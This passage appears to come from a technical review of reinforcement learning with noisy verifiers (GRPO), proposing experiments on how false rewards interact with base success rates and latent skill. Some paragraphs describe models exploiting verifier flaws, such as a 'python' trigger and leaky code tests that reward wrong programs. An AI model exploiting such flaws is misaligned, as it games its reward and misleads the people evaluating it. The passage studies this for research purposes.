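| with 300 combinations | 19.2 | 53.3 | 86.8 | 97.1 |
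| Gemma-3-1B, components only | 0 | 0 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| with 100 combinations | 54.8 | 63.3 | 97.9 | 99.1 |

Knowing the components was not enough for either Qwen model. Gemma, the apparent exception, could already solve a few of the training problems before reinforcement learning began. Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 tries, so GRPO had some correct answers to reinforce. Gemma went on to solve about half the test problems, up from a pass@64 of zero. That zero was due to sample size, since at the rate Qu found, a test on 150 problems would show no successes about 64 per cent of the time.

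Those six prompts also show how vulnerable such a start is to noise. Sampling 2,000 prompts 64 times each gives 128,000 answers. A verifier with a 10 per cent false positive rate would have rewarded about 12,800 wrong answers and perhaps half a dozen right ones. Qu's verifier made no such errors, so whether Gemma would still have learned the combinations remains an open question.

Another result shows that testing components in isolation can miss a skill that the model uses in context. Some copies were trained on the first operation by itself, but on the second only within 300 worked combinations. They could then solve a few complete problems, and GRPO raised their pass@1 to between 17 and 40 per cent. Yet they failed almost every time when Qu tested them on the second operation alone.

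The study controls exposure less tightly than the two experiments with purpose-built corpora because it fine-tunes existing models. Those models had surely been trained on some form of digit-shifting and addition before Qu fine-tuned them on these versions.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Purpose-built corpora are easy to control but very unlike real text. Two other studies give up some of that control to use models closer to ordinary ones. They take checkpoints from the middle of pretraining and apply reinforcement learning to each.

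In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised the model's pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from about 2 to about 18 per cent. The comparison is fairer than many because the base model had eight worked examples in its prompt, while the trained model had none.

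Their results offer a second explanation of the dispute about sharpening: much of the evidence for it may reflect the usual practice of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. When they fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions before applying reinforcement learning, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. When they applied reinforcement learning directly, both rose. They suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during fine-tuning, which left it less to discover. Still, the rise in pass@32 from direct training could also come from amplifying solutions that the base model finds once in a few hundred tries.

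Direct reinforcement learning helped less on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining made the gain much larger. Quadrupling the model's size instead improved the base model but did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning.

Early checkpoints were also unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve only because of the random seed, and the main results come from the runs that worked. In one pair of runs, the training rewards were nearly identical but the test scores diverged. Researchers training such a model with wrong rewards could easily mistake the effect of an unlucky seed for damage from noise.

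### What random-reward gains measure

Mao and colleagues trained checkpoints of OLMo-2, whose developers publish its training data, with true and random rewards. They divide the model's development into three stages. In the first, neither kind of reward helps. After 34 billion tokens, for example, each produced an average gain of about half a point on generated arithmetic. In the second, true rewards work well and random ones barely help. The third comes when training moves to a more selective mix of text, and random rewards sometimes produce large gains too.

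A model reaches the stages at different times for different tasks. After 462 billion tokens, the best run with true rewards scored 97.5 per cent on questions that require looking up invented facts in the prompt, but only 8.5 per cent on arithmetic. The third stage is also far from stable, since the average gain from random rewards exceeded 10 points at only three of its twelve checkpoints.

Mao and colleagues describe their method as a probe of "reachability", or how far a model can improve under a given training procedure and budget. The average gain from random rewards measures how far this one procedure can take the model without information about which answers are correct. This is only a lower bound, so a small gain cannot show that a checkpoint lacks a skill. A large gain also does not prove, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge, that the complete skill existed beforehand, because the model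 might simply have settled on a better way of writing answers. The gain from the best of several runs measures something different, because choosing a run by its test score uses information about the correct answers. Choosing one run out of eight gives at most three bits of that information, but the best run can still score tens of points above the average.

A gain from random rewards does not measure how well a model tolerates noise. The experiment tests only the two ends of the scale, random rewards (a J of 0) and true rewards (a J of 1). At the end of ordinary pretraining, OLMo-2 gained a lot with true rewards and a little with random ones. These results are compatible with a model that keeps nearly all of its gain at a J of 0.4, and also with one that loses nearly all of it.

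### Where the noise is missing

None of these studies trained a model at a series of flip rates. Zhang's, Qu's and Bansal's groups used accurate answer checks, and Mao and colleagues compared accurate rewards with random ones.

A few of the rewards contained natural errors. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary reward checked only the final number, so it accepted right answers with wrong reasoning. When they also rewarded correct steps, pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4 to 5 per cent. Abdulsalam and colleagues' reward similarly accepted invalid rewrites, and GRPO still found valid shortcuts. If a verifier is meant to certify the whole solution, these errors are systematic false positives, and models learned new combinations despite them. But the errors only favour solutions that end in correct answers, so they are much milder than accepting wrong answers.

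Rahman and colleagues used wrong labels and also changed Llama's training history in a controlled way, by training it on more mathematical text, but most of the model's pretraining remained unknown.

### A matched pair

The missing experiment needs two models that succeed equally often on the same problems for different reasons. A "latent" model would have learned the whole skill in pretraining but would rarely display it. A "components" model would have learned only the parts and would occasionally succeed by combining them. If the same flip rates harmed one model more, their starting success rates could not explain the difference.

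Zhang and colleagues' generator would suit this well. Let the skill be solving school problems with 11 to 14 operations.

1. Pretrain the components model on problems with up to 10 operations. Include long school problems only after cutting them into shorter ones.
2. Sample many solutions to the uncut long problems from this model, and keep them all, right and wrong.
3. Pretrain the latent model from scratch on a corpus of the same size, with whole long problems in place of the pieces. Under the heading "Model answer", give each its correct solution. Without the heading, give it one of the solutions sampled from the components model.
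4. Run reinforcement learning and the main tests on prompts without the heading.

Without the heading, the latent model should behave like the components model, including its success rate and typical mistakes. With the heading, it should solve nearly every problem, which would show that it has the skill. Both corpora should use the heading on short problems, so that it is equally familiar to both models. Cutting up the long problems serves the same purpose as Abdulsalam and colleagues' control corpus, because both models are trained on each operation about equally often, but only the latent model is trained on whole long solutions.

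The imitation will not be perfect. If the latent model succeeds too often without the heading, the experimenter can correct this by lowering the share of correct solutions among the samples and pretraining the model again.

### What has to match

The two models need similar success rates on each problem, or at least the same spread of rates across problems, because two models with the same average can differ in how much they learn from GRPO. Suppose that both solve 2 per cent of long problems in one try. If one model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem, about 15 per cent of its groups of eight attempts contain a success that the model can learn from. If the other always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the rest, each of its groups contains only successes or only failures, so it learns nothing even from perfect rewards.

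Qu's results happen to include two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had similar pass@64 scores before reinforcement learning, 9.3 and 7.3 per cent, but very different pass@1 scores, 0.5 and 4.6 per cent. The pass@1 scores differed because the first copy succeeded occasionally on many problems, while the second solved only a few but did so often. Despite its lower initial pass@1, the first copy finished ahead, at 39.9 per cent against 31.1.

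The experimenter should also confirm that the components model knows the components. Given the failures on isolated questions in Qu's study, a better test is to give the model the start of a correct solution and ask it to carry out the next step.

Even closely matched models differ in how readily they learn. The two OLMo-2 checkpoints that both started at 3.5 per cent ended far apart when trained with correct rewards. How readily a model learns is part of what separates a latent skill from a set of components, so this difference is not a flaw in the design, but it is another reason to compare each noisy run with a clean run of the same model.

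### What each hypothesis predicts

Both models would train with clean rewards, with 10, 20 and 40 per cent of single-answer rewards flipped, and with random rewards. At a starting success rate of 2 per cent, 1,000 sampled answers include 20 correct ones. This is what the verifier would reward at the beginning:

| Flip rate | J | Correct answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
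| 0 | 1.0 | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 18 | 98 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 16 | 196 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 12 | 392 |

If models tolerate noisy rewards because they already have the skill, the latent model should do nearly as well at the lower flip rates as it does with clean rewards, while the components model should stall or settle at a lower level. More training should not close the gap.

If a J above zero is enough, both models should eventually reach the level of their own clean runs. Noise should also slow them by about the same factor over the same stretch of progress, such as the rise from 2 to 10 per cent. The latent model will probably learn faster even with clean rewards, since one lucky success may push it towards its "Model answer" habits on every problem. A comparison over the whole run could therefore mislead, because wrong rewards matter less once correct answers are common.

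The result could easily fall in between. The components model might reach its clean level but need thirty times as many updates as it would with clean rewards, while the latent model needs three times as many. The claim about J would then be right about the level the models eventually reach, but prior skill would still determine whether reaching it is practical.

The random-reward runs would also test how well random rewards measure elicitation. Researchers have been using them for this without knowing how much there was to elicit, which they would know in this experiment. If the latent model did not improve with random rewards, a small gain in other experiments would be poor evidence that a skill is absent. A large gain would be poor evidence that the skill is present if the components model improved as much as the latent one.

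Because Bansal and colleagues had trouble with seeds, the experiment should be repeated many times, including the pretraining. Twenty reinforcement learning runs on a single pair of models would provide a lot of evidence about those two models but little about latent skills. Four pairs would require 8 pretraining runs and, with four runs per model under each of five reward conditions, 160 reinforcement learning runs. With 100 million parameters per model, this is realistic for a university group.

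### Would it tell us anything about large models?

A small model pretrained on stories about zoos and schools may not behave like a large one. Zhang and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens and were never trained on ordinary sentences. A large model has thousands of overlapping skills, and one of them might compensate when wrong rewards damage another. It might also have more ways to exploit a faulty verifier. The small models' rarely used skills are also tied to a heading, which is not the case in real models.

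The best reply is to repeat the comparison in a larger model, and Abdulsalam and colleagues have shown how. They trained Qwen3-4B, which is about a hundred times the size of their own model, to simplify logical circuits. To keep its existing knowledge from affecting the results, they replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens and taught it their meanings by fine-tuning it on single steps. They then tested it on four sets of 40 problems that were too long to solve one step at a time. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 tries. The starting model had rarely solved any, even with 1,024 tries. Every success used a valid shortcut, as in the small model.

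The larger model also used one kind of shortcut that training had never required, on 7 of the 9 circuits where that shortcut applied. It had 11 opportunities to find another kind, which works on a different principle, and never did.

An experimenter could use the same method to train a matched pair of models. One copy of Qwen3-4B would learn the single steps, and the other would also learn the shortcuts under a heading. The experimenter would not know everything the two copies have in common, but would know how they differ, and the comparison depends on that difference.

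This reply is incomplete because the agreement between the small and large models is for clean rewards, and they could still respond differently to wrong ones. Running the pair at three sizes, say 100 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, would show whether the gap between latent and components models shrinks, grows or stays the same. A steady gap would be decent grounds for expecting it in larger models. If it shrank quickly, the small-model result would be weak evidence about the systems developers use.

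The experimenter could also hide the skill by teaching a model to solve long school problems, then continuing pretraining on other text until its success rate on those problems falls to 2 per cent. A skill that has faded through disuse is closer to what pretraining on a real corpus might produce. It is also harder to match, because the experimenter can no longer choose the model's mistakes.

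## Crossing noise rates with base success rates

The matched pair holds the base success rate fixed and changes what the model learned in pretraining. A grid of runs could instead combine several base success rates with several noise rates, to show how much the damage from a given noise rate depends on the base success rate.

At first sight it should depend a great deal. If a model solves a task with probability s, and the verifier has a false positive rate a and a false negative rate b, the share of rewarded answers that are correct is

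s(1 − b) / [s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a]

If 20 per cent of rewards are flipped, a and b are both 0.2. The share of rewarded answers that are right is then 80 per cent at a base success rate of 0.5, about 4 per cent at 0.01 and 0.04 per cent (one in 2,500) at 0.0001.

### Variance without bias

Random false positives, however, add variance to the update without biasing it towards any particular mistake. If a model gives 1,000 answers at a success rate of 0.01 and 20 per cent of the rewards are flipped at random, the 990 wrong answers receive about 198 of the 206 rewards, and the average reward is 0.206. Right answers receive 0.8 on average, which is 0.594 above the mean, and wrong answers receive 0.2, which is 0.006 below it. The average update therefore still favours right answers, even though most rewards go to wrong ones.

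This holds only if the errors are random. Egashira and colleagues tested a middle case, a verifier that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" only some of the time. Training collapsed when the trigger always worked, but when it worked half the time, the model stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. This is reassuring for tasks the model can do, where a right answer earns more reward on average than the trigger. The result may not apply to tasks the model nearly always fails, because an answer rewarded half the time would earn more than almost anything else it produces.

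*SPEED-RL* (2025) shows that, even with perfect rewards, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient deteriorates as the success rate on a prompt approaches 0 or 100 per cent. False positives add more noise where the signal is already weak.

### How fast success grows

Rad and colleagues base their claim that noise changes only the speed of learning on an equation they derive for that speed. In the simplest case, the model answers correctly with probability s and incorrectly otherwise. A single number z, the logarithm of the odds s/(1 − s), determines s.

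1. A right answer changes z by its advantage times (1 − s), and a wrong answer changes z by its advantage times −s. Averaged over both, z moves by s(1 − s) times the gap between their average advantages.
2. Right answers earn J more than wrong ones on average, and GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ. The gap is therefore J/σ.
3. A small change in z changes s by s(1 − s) times as much.

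Together these give

ds/dt = η × J × s²(1 − s)² / σ

where t counts updates and η is the learning rate. The standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q = a + Js is the share of answers that earn a reward.

With clean rewards, J is 1 and σ is √(s(1 − s)), so growth is proportional to s^(3/2) when s is small. With false positives, σ levels off at √(a(1 − a)) as s shrinks, which is 0.4 for a 20 per cent rate, and growth is proportional to s². When the success rate falls by a factor of 100, growth therefore slows by a factor of 1,000 with clean rewards and 10,000 with false positives.

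False negatives have no such effect at low success rates. If they are the only errors, σ still shrinks with s, and a false-negative rate of 20 per cent slows early learning by only about 12 per cent.

With 20 per cent of rewards flipped, a model that starts at a 1 per cent success rate would take about 4.5 times as long to reach 10 per cent as it would with clean rewards, and one that starts at 0.01 per cent would take about 34 times as long. Rad and colleagues summarise the slowdown as 1/J, which is 1.67 here, but their equation gives that figure only when the model is right half the time. The theory that noise changes only speed therefore predicts an interaction between noise and base success, so finding one in an experiment would not refute the theory.

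### Small groups change the prediction

The equation uses the true mean and standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO would with a very large group. At a success rate of 0.0001, it gives a right answer a clean advantage of about 100. In a group of eight, a lone right answer gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65.

The correction is fairly simple. When n of G answers earn a reward, the advantages of those n add up to √(n(G − n)). Let M be the average of this total over many groups, divided by G. Replacing 1/σ in the equation with M/σ² makes it exact for any group size, as long as each update is small. These are the resulting delays in reaching 10 per cent success with 20 per cent flips, relative to clean training with the same group size:

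| Starting success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0 times | 3.8 times | 4.5 times |
| 0.0001 | 2.1 times | 5.3 times | 34 times |

With groups of eight, the interaction between noise and the starting success rate almost disappears. Small groups waste most of the value of a rare success even when rewards are clean, so noise has less to spoil, although small groups don't cope with it any better. Starting from a success rate of 0.0001, going from 8 to 64 answers per group cuts the number of updates by two thirds with clean rewards but by only 15 per cent with noisy ones.

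These figures describe average progress and leave out the randomness of each update. The estimate used for zorn, based on q(1 − q)/J², gives the number of samples needed to average that randomness out. Flips of 20 per cent initially multiply that number by 46 at a success rate of 0.01 and by about 4,400 at 0.0001. If the learning rate is low enough, the averaging happens over many updates and the delay stays near the table's figure, but if it is too high, random updates can eliminate a rare right answer before it spreads. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a population can lose a useful gene by chance. An experiment with groups of eight could therefore still find a strong interaction, caused by variance.

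The theory makes other assumptions that a real run may break. It treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so progress on easy prompts can help with hard ones. It also assumes the verifier's errors are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) challenges this assumption, because answers to one prompt often share a format and so tend to cause errors in the same checker. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight, though differences in difficulty between prompts may explain some of it.

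In the full version of the theory, learning speed also depends on how many methods the model spreads its answers over, with more methods making learning slower. With ten equally likely right methods and ten equally likely wrong ones, the model initially learns ten times more slowly than with one of each. It can therefore learn two tasks with the same base success rate at very different speeds, so each noisy run needs a clean run on the same task for comparison.

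### What the code experiments show

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 updates, with groups of eight and single-answer flips. The model solved 12.8 per cent of the validation problems before training. These are averages of five runs:

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
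| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicts the direction well. The claim about the endpoint has much less support, because none of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one. Rad and colleagues take no position on what longer training would do. They also report averages over all problems, so the table cannot show whether noise did more harm on the problems the model rarely solved.

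The equation also predicts that, at equal rates, false positives slow learning more than false negatives when the success rate is below a half, and less when it is above. The two runs with a J of 0.3 fit this prediction, since the model's success rate was far below a half and false positives did more harm.

### Does extra compute close the gap?

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that compute cannot replace a good verifier, in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. They crossed six false positive rates with six false negative rates, from 0 to 50 per cent, and repeated the grid with 8, 16 and 32 answers per prompt. More answers raised accuracy at every noise level but did not remove the gap caused by noise.

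The experiment added compute by sampling more answers, whereas the theory concerns compute spent on more updates. Every run lasted one pass through the data, so the extra sampling did not add updates. According to the equation, noisy runs need more updates and larger groups barely raise their average speed, so the gap should persist as groups grow. Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one pass because the training reward had levelled off well before then, which is some evidence against slow progress. But they note in their appendix that noisy runs take considerably more steps to reach their final accuracy, and that they did not explore this trade-off.

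A result in the same appendix qualifies the main finding. With 64 answers per prompt and 30 per cent flips, the larger model did better than it did with 4 answers per prompt and no flips. Extra sampling therefore compensated for the noise to some extent, but it took 16 times as many answers.

The paper also says that false negatives do more harm than false positives, contrary to Rad and colleagues. Its fitted equations don't support this very well. They give these changes in final accuracy relative to a perfect verifier:

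| Errors | 1.5-billion model | 0.5-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% false positives only | +8.5 points | −6.1 points |
| 30% false negatives only | +7.8 points | −2.1 points |
| 30% of both | −1.4 points | −16.6 points |

For the larger model, the equation predicts that both kinds of error help by about the same amount, which probably reflects a poor fit near zero noise. For the smaller model, false positives do more harm than false negatives. With a perfect verifier and eight answers per prompt, the equations put the larger model at 61 per cent and the smaller at 40 per cent, on either side of one half. The greater harm from false positives in the smaller model therefore agrees with the theory, and so does the fact that false negatives help very slightly less than false positives in the larger one. This evidence is only suggestive, because each cell has one run.

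Theory also offers a way for noise to lower the endpoint. Many recipes penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that under such a penalty, noisy rewards lead to a strictly lower final success rate, however long training lasts. In their idealised model, and leaving out a small stabilising constant, training ends where

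final odds = starting odds × exp(J / (βσ))

Here β is the strength of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards at the end. With 20 per cent of rewards flipped and a β of 0.2, a model that starts with a success rate of 0.5 ends above 99.9 per cent, one that starts at 0.01 ends at about 91 per cent, and one that starts at 0.0001 ends at about 9 per cent. With clean rewards, all three end close to 100 per cent. So when the penalty is strong, noise can lower the final success rate as well as slow learning, mainly where success is rare at the start.

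Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts that a penalty lowers the endpoint, but they ran their experiments without one. Mitsuhashi and colleagues used a penalty of 0.01. By the formula above, that is too weak to leave a visible gap, so the gap in their results is more likely due to too few updates.

### The grid

The grid's rows would be base success rates of 0.5, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and its columns would be flip rates of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent. Each noisy cell would have three versions, with false positives only, false negatives only, and both at the same rate. The main runs should have no penalty for moving away from the original model, since the theory allows a lower endpoint with such a penalty.

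The flips must apply to single answers, because whole-group flips produce no update when all the answers are wrong. With single-answer flips at 20 per cent, 83 per cent of all-wrong groups of eight produce an update. At a base success rate of 0.0001, nearly every group is all wrong, so whole-group flips would leave most of the bottom row without visible noise.

Whole-group flips also cannot separate the effects of false positives from those of false negatives. Plesner and colleagues analyze the case where the experimenter draws one false-positive decision and one false-negative decision for the whole group, with probabilities a and b. The advantages stay the same with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), change sign with probability ab, and otherwise become zero. Swapping a and b changes none of these probabilities.

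Whole-group flips are still a useful comparison because they scale the average advantage by 1 − 2f at every base success rate. Flipping 20 per cent of groups should therefore slow learning in every row by the same factor of 1.67. If only single-answer flips do more damage in the lower rows, the cause must be the updates from all-wrong groups.

Here is how much the corrected equation says that flips of both kinds should slow learning at the start of training:

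| Flip rate | Base success 0.5, any group size | Near 0, groups of 8 | Near 0, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 3.0 times |
| 20% | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 5.4 times |
| 40% | 5.0 times | 7.0 times | 20 times |

"Near 0" means that a group rarely contains more than one right answer. Because the predictions differ so much between the last two columns, the experiment should repeat the clean and 20 per cent cells with groups of 64.

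Separating false positives from false negatives matters most in the lower rows. With groups of eight, a 20 per cent false positive rate alone should slow early learning by a factor of 1.6, and a 20 per cent false negative rate alone by 1.25. With groups of 64, the difference between the two slowdowns should be much larger. A false negative on the only right answer makes the whole group look wrong. *TinyV* (2025) observed this effect in ordinary mathematics training, where correcting false negatives reduced the share of all-wrong groups, especially early on.

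### Separating difficulty from competence

A model's base success rate can be low because the task is long or because the model knows little about it. The hypothesis that existing ability protects against noise is about the model's knowledge, so the grid needs to vary the base success rate in two ways, by task length and by how much the model knows.

One way to vary the base success rate is to change the number of steps in the task while the model's skill at each step stays the same. If a model gets each step right half the time, independently, tasks with 1, 3, 7, 10 and 13 steps give success rates of about 0.5, 0.13, 0.008, 0.001 and 0.0001, close to the five rows. Another way is to keep the number of steps fixed and vary how many examples of the task the model saw before reinforcement learning. The zoo and school problems of Zhang, Neubig and Yue would suit both series, because their generator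 controls the number of operations and the pretraining corpus.

The important comparison is between cells with the same success rate. One model might solve a seven-step task once in a hundred tries because it gets each step right 52 per cent of the time. Another might solve a three-step task equally often with only 22 per cent accuracy per step. If noise harms both equally, the success rate explains the damage and per-step competence adds nothing to the explanation. If noise harms the second model more, its lower competence matters independently of the success rate.

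Exposure is the harder of the two to control. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the errors left after fine-tuning on worked examples were mostly identical across samples. Such a model solves some problems every time and never solves others. As with the matched pair, the experimenter should match the spread of success rates across problems as well as the average, and exclude problems that guessing could solve at close to the target rate.

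Measuring base success rates takes far more samples than researchers usually draw. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) checked how reliably repeated sampling identifies the problems that a model solves at most one time in ten. When they made two lists of these problems, each from 8 to 16 answers per problem, only 63 to 73 per cent of the problems on either list were on both. They project that 90 per cent agreement would take about 242 answers per problem. An earlier procedure had excluded 218 problems because some training run never earned a reward on them, but the model solved 116 of these at least once in 128 later tries.

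Their remedy is to pool all the answers into one estimate per problem, instead of labelling each problem several times and combining the labels. The bottom row needs even more samples. At a success rate of 0.0001, sampling 2,000 problems 500 times each would yield about 100 right answers, which is enough to estimate the row's average to within about 10 per cent but too few to show much about any single problem.

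### Outcomes and the interaction test

The main outcome should be the delay, which is the number of updates a noisy run needs to reach a target success rate divided by the number clean runs need on the same task. The target could be 10 per cent for the three lowest rows, 50 per cent for the row that starts at 0.1 and 90 per cent for the top row. The experimenter should also record the success rate at which each run settles, its pass@k, and how many runs collapse. An exact checker not used in training should do all the scoring.

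The gap in final accuracy after a fixed number of updates would be a poor main outcome, because a point means something different on each benchmark and the gap doesn't separate slower learning from a lower maximum accuracy. In Zhu and Kang's sweep of noise rates, training on only wrong labels lowered accuracy by 11.4 points on AIME, the hardest of three benchmarks, and by 8.6 points on MATH-500. The larger drop on AIME may not mean that noise does more harm on harder problems.

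Every row also needs a random-reward control. In the 20 per cent column, the control should reward each answer with a probability of 20 per cent, whether it is right or wrong. A coin toss that rewards half of all answers would add more variance in the lower rows than the noise it stands in for. At a base success rate of 0.0001, the noisy verifier initially rewards 20.006 per cent of answers and the control 20 per cent. If the noisy run improves and the control does not, the model has learned from that small difference. If both improve equally, the gain came from a change of format or habit.

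Since both hypotheses allow noise to do more harm at low success rates, the test should compare each delay with the one the corrected equation predicts for that target, noise rate and group size. The ratio of observed to predicted delay has different implications depending on where it rises:

- **The ratio stays flat across rows and is the same in both series.** A J above zero is enough, and the equation describes its price.
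- **It rises towards the bottom row equally in both series.** Rare success makes noise more harmful than the average update suggests, probably through variance. Larger batches or a lower learning rate should reduce the effect.
- **It rises more where exposure is low, at the same success rate.** Existing competence protects the model.

The last result would support the first hypothesis, particularly if the low-exposure runs also settled below their clean level. A noisy run that never reaches its target has no measured delay, so the analysis should treat its delay as longer than the time allowed. Dropping the run would make noise look less harmful than it is.

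### Fixing the rules in advance

A grid this large gives researchers many ways to find a pattern after the fact. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) shows how to prevent that. Zhang trained three small models to write Python, rewarding them with either a benchmark's original tests, about three per problem, or a stricter set of about 105. The original tests accept some wrong programs, and they accept the same ones every time.

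Before collecting any pilot data, Zhang decided that a drop of less than 1.5 points on held-out problems would count as harmless. For the main model, with five runs per arm, the leaky tests lowered the held-out score by 0.20 points, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. Because that bound is below the 1.5-point margin, the result supports a claim that the harm is small, which a non-significant difference alone would not. The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the leaky tests. The wrong programs also appeared in samples from the untrained models, which suggests that training rewarded existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones.

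The study labels each result as confirmatory or exploratory and reports its failures. Two planned checks of its labelling method failed before the main runs, one of them because its pass mark was unrealistic. Zhang then required a calculation before each check showing at least an 80 per cent chance of passing if the method works. The measured harm was exactly zero on the 20 held-out problems with the leakiest tests, but the model had failed to solve 17 of them before training and neither arm improved, so the leak had no gains to reduce. A zero in the bottom row of the grid could mislead for the same reason.

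A reasonable margin for the grid is a factor of two, so the experimenter would count the equation as adequate if the ratio of observed to predicted delay differs by less than that between the top and bottom rows. Suppose that identical runs typically differ in speed by a factor of about 1.5. Comparing two rows involves four cells, a noisy and a clean one from each row. With five runs per cell, the 90 per cent confidence interval would extend by a factor of 1.9 in each direction, almost as wide as the margin. Ten runs per cell would reduce this to about 1.5, so the cells used in the main test need ten.

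The clean runs should come first, because the stopping rules depend on them. By the equation, with groups of eight, clean training needs about 100 times as many updates to reach a 10 per cent success rate from 0.0001 as from 0.01, though transfer between problems should reduce this. If every row got the same number of updates, the bottom row would therefore fail for reasons unrelated to noise. Noisy runs could instead last ten times as long as the clean runs in their row, or thirty times as long at a 40 per cent flip rate. If the clean runs in a row don't reach the target within a limit set beforehand, the experimenters should drop that row and report that they did. They should not stop any run because its test score looks good.

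A pilot may still show that the plan was wrong. In the pilot for *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 15 steps of reinforcement learning left the model's performance unchanged, while training on 1,200 worked examples nearly solved the benchmark. The researchers rightly changed their question in writing before the full run. The entire study cost $8.69 in compute.

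### How many runs

Each row has one clean cell, twelve noisy cells and a random-reward control. Five rows in each of two series make 140 cells, or 700 runs with five seeds each. The extra seeds for the main test add 100 runs, the groups of 64 add another 100, and whole-group flips at 20 per cent add 50, for a total of about 950.

Plesner and colleagues needed about 64 hours on an H100 processor for each run with models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. At that rate the grid would take about 61,000 hours, not counting the extra time for longer runs in the lower rows. Models of 100 million parameters, like those trained on the zoo and school problems, would need far less compute and would let researchers control exposure from the start of pretraining.

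A first stage could be much smaller, with 90 runs covering three base success rates (0.5, 0.01 and 0.001), three kinds of reward (clean, 20 per cent flips and random), two series and five seeds. That is enough to reveal a large interaction and to measure how much results vary between seeds, which determines how many seeds the full grid needs.

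## Tasks the model never solves before training

The model still succeeds once in 10,000 tries in the bottom row of that grid, but there are other tasks on which nobody has ever seen it succeed. On those tasks, clean binary rewards give GRPO no gradient. If the verifier accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers at random, about 8 per cent of groups of eight answers produce an update, always in favour of a wrong answer.

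On these tasks, a run with clean rewards doesn't improve, while a run with noisy rewards drifts. Researchers usually measure noise tolerance as the share of the clean run's gain that the noisy run keeps, but that measure is useless here because the clean run gains nothing. Experimenters first need a training recipe that improves the model with clean rewards, and can then add false positives to those rewards.

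### How small is a zero?

If n independent tries all fail, the success rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Repeated failures cannot prove that a model's success rate on a problem is zero. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) counts a problem as hard after 64 failures, which is still consistent with a success rate as high as 4.6 per cent. Plain GRPO brought little or no improvement on such problems, so the real rates were probably much lower. Pooling results from many problems limits only the average success rate. If a model fails 100 problems 128 times each, its average success rate is probably below 1 in 4,300, but it might still solve one of those problems 2 per cent of the time.

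Selecting problems because a model failed them also makes them look harder than they are. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) selected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. When retested on these problems, the same model succeeded in 0.57 per cent of attempts. A problem with that success rate has a 48 per cent chance of being failed 128 times in a row and so being selected.

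The same bias can make a method look better than it is. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examines eight problems that one method had solved within 16 tries and two other models had not. With 256 tries, the successful method's accuracy on them fell from 9.4 to 3.6 per cent. The base model had failed all 128 of its tries on these problems, but got three right when its answers had to begin with "Alright, I". Three successes could be luck, but a bound on the success rate still applies only to the prompt and sampling settings used to measure it.

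### Graph search with no rewards

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested several remedies on star-shaped graphs, in which branches run outwards from a central node. The model gets a list of connections and must write the path from the centre to a specified tip. On graphs with ten branches of length ten, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never earned a reward.

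A clean run in which no answer earns a reward can also be used to estimate the base model's success rate, because such a run barely changes the model. The runs lasted up to 1,000 updates, with five answers per prompt. If the stated batch size of 32 counts prompts, a full run sampled 160,000 answers, and the base success rate was probably below 1 in 53,000.

All four training methods failed:

| Method | How it should help | What happened |
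|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant | no special help | every reward was zero |
| VinePPO | credits each step by how much it raises the success rate of sampled continuations | no continuation succeeded |
| Rewarding Progress | does the same, but a second model writes the continuations | no success, even with a capable second model |
| Best-of-N fine-tuning | aims for one success among several tries | the model often degenerated into repeating characters |

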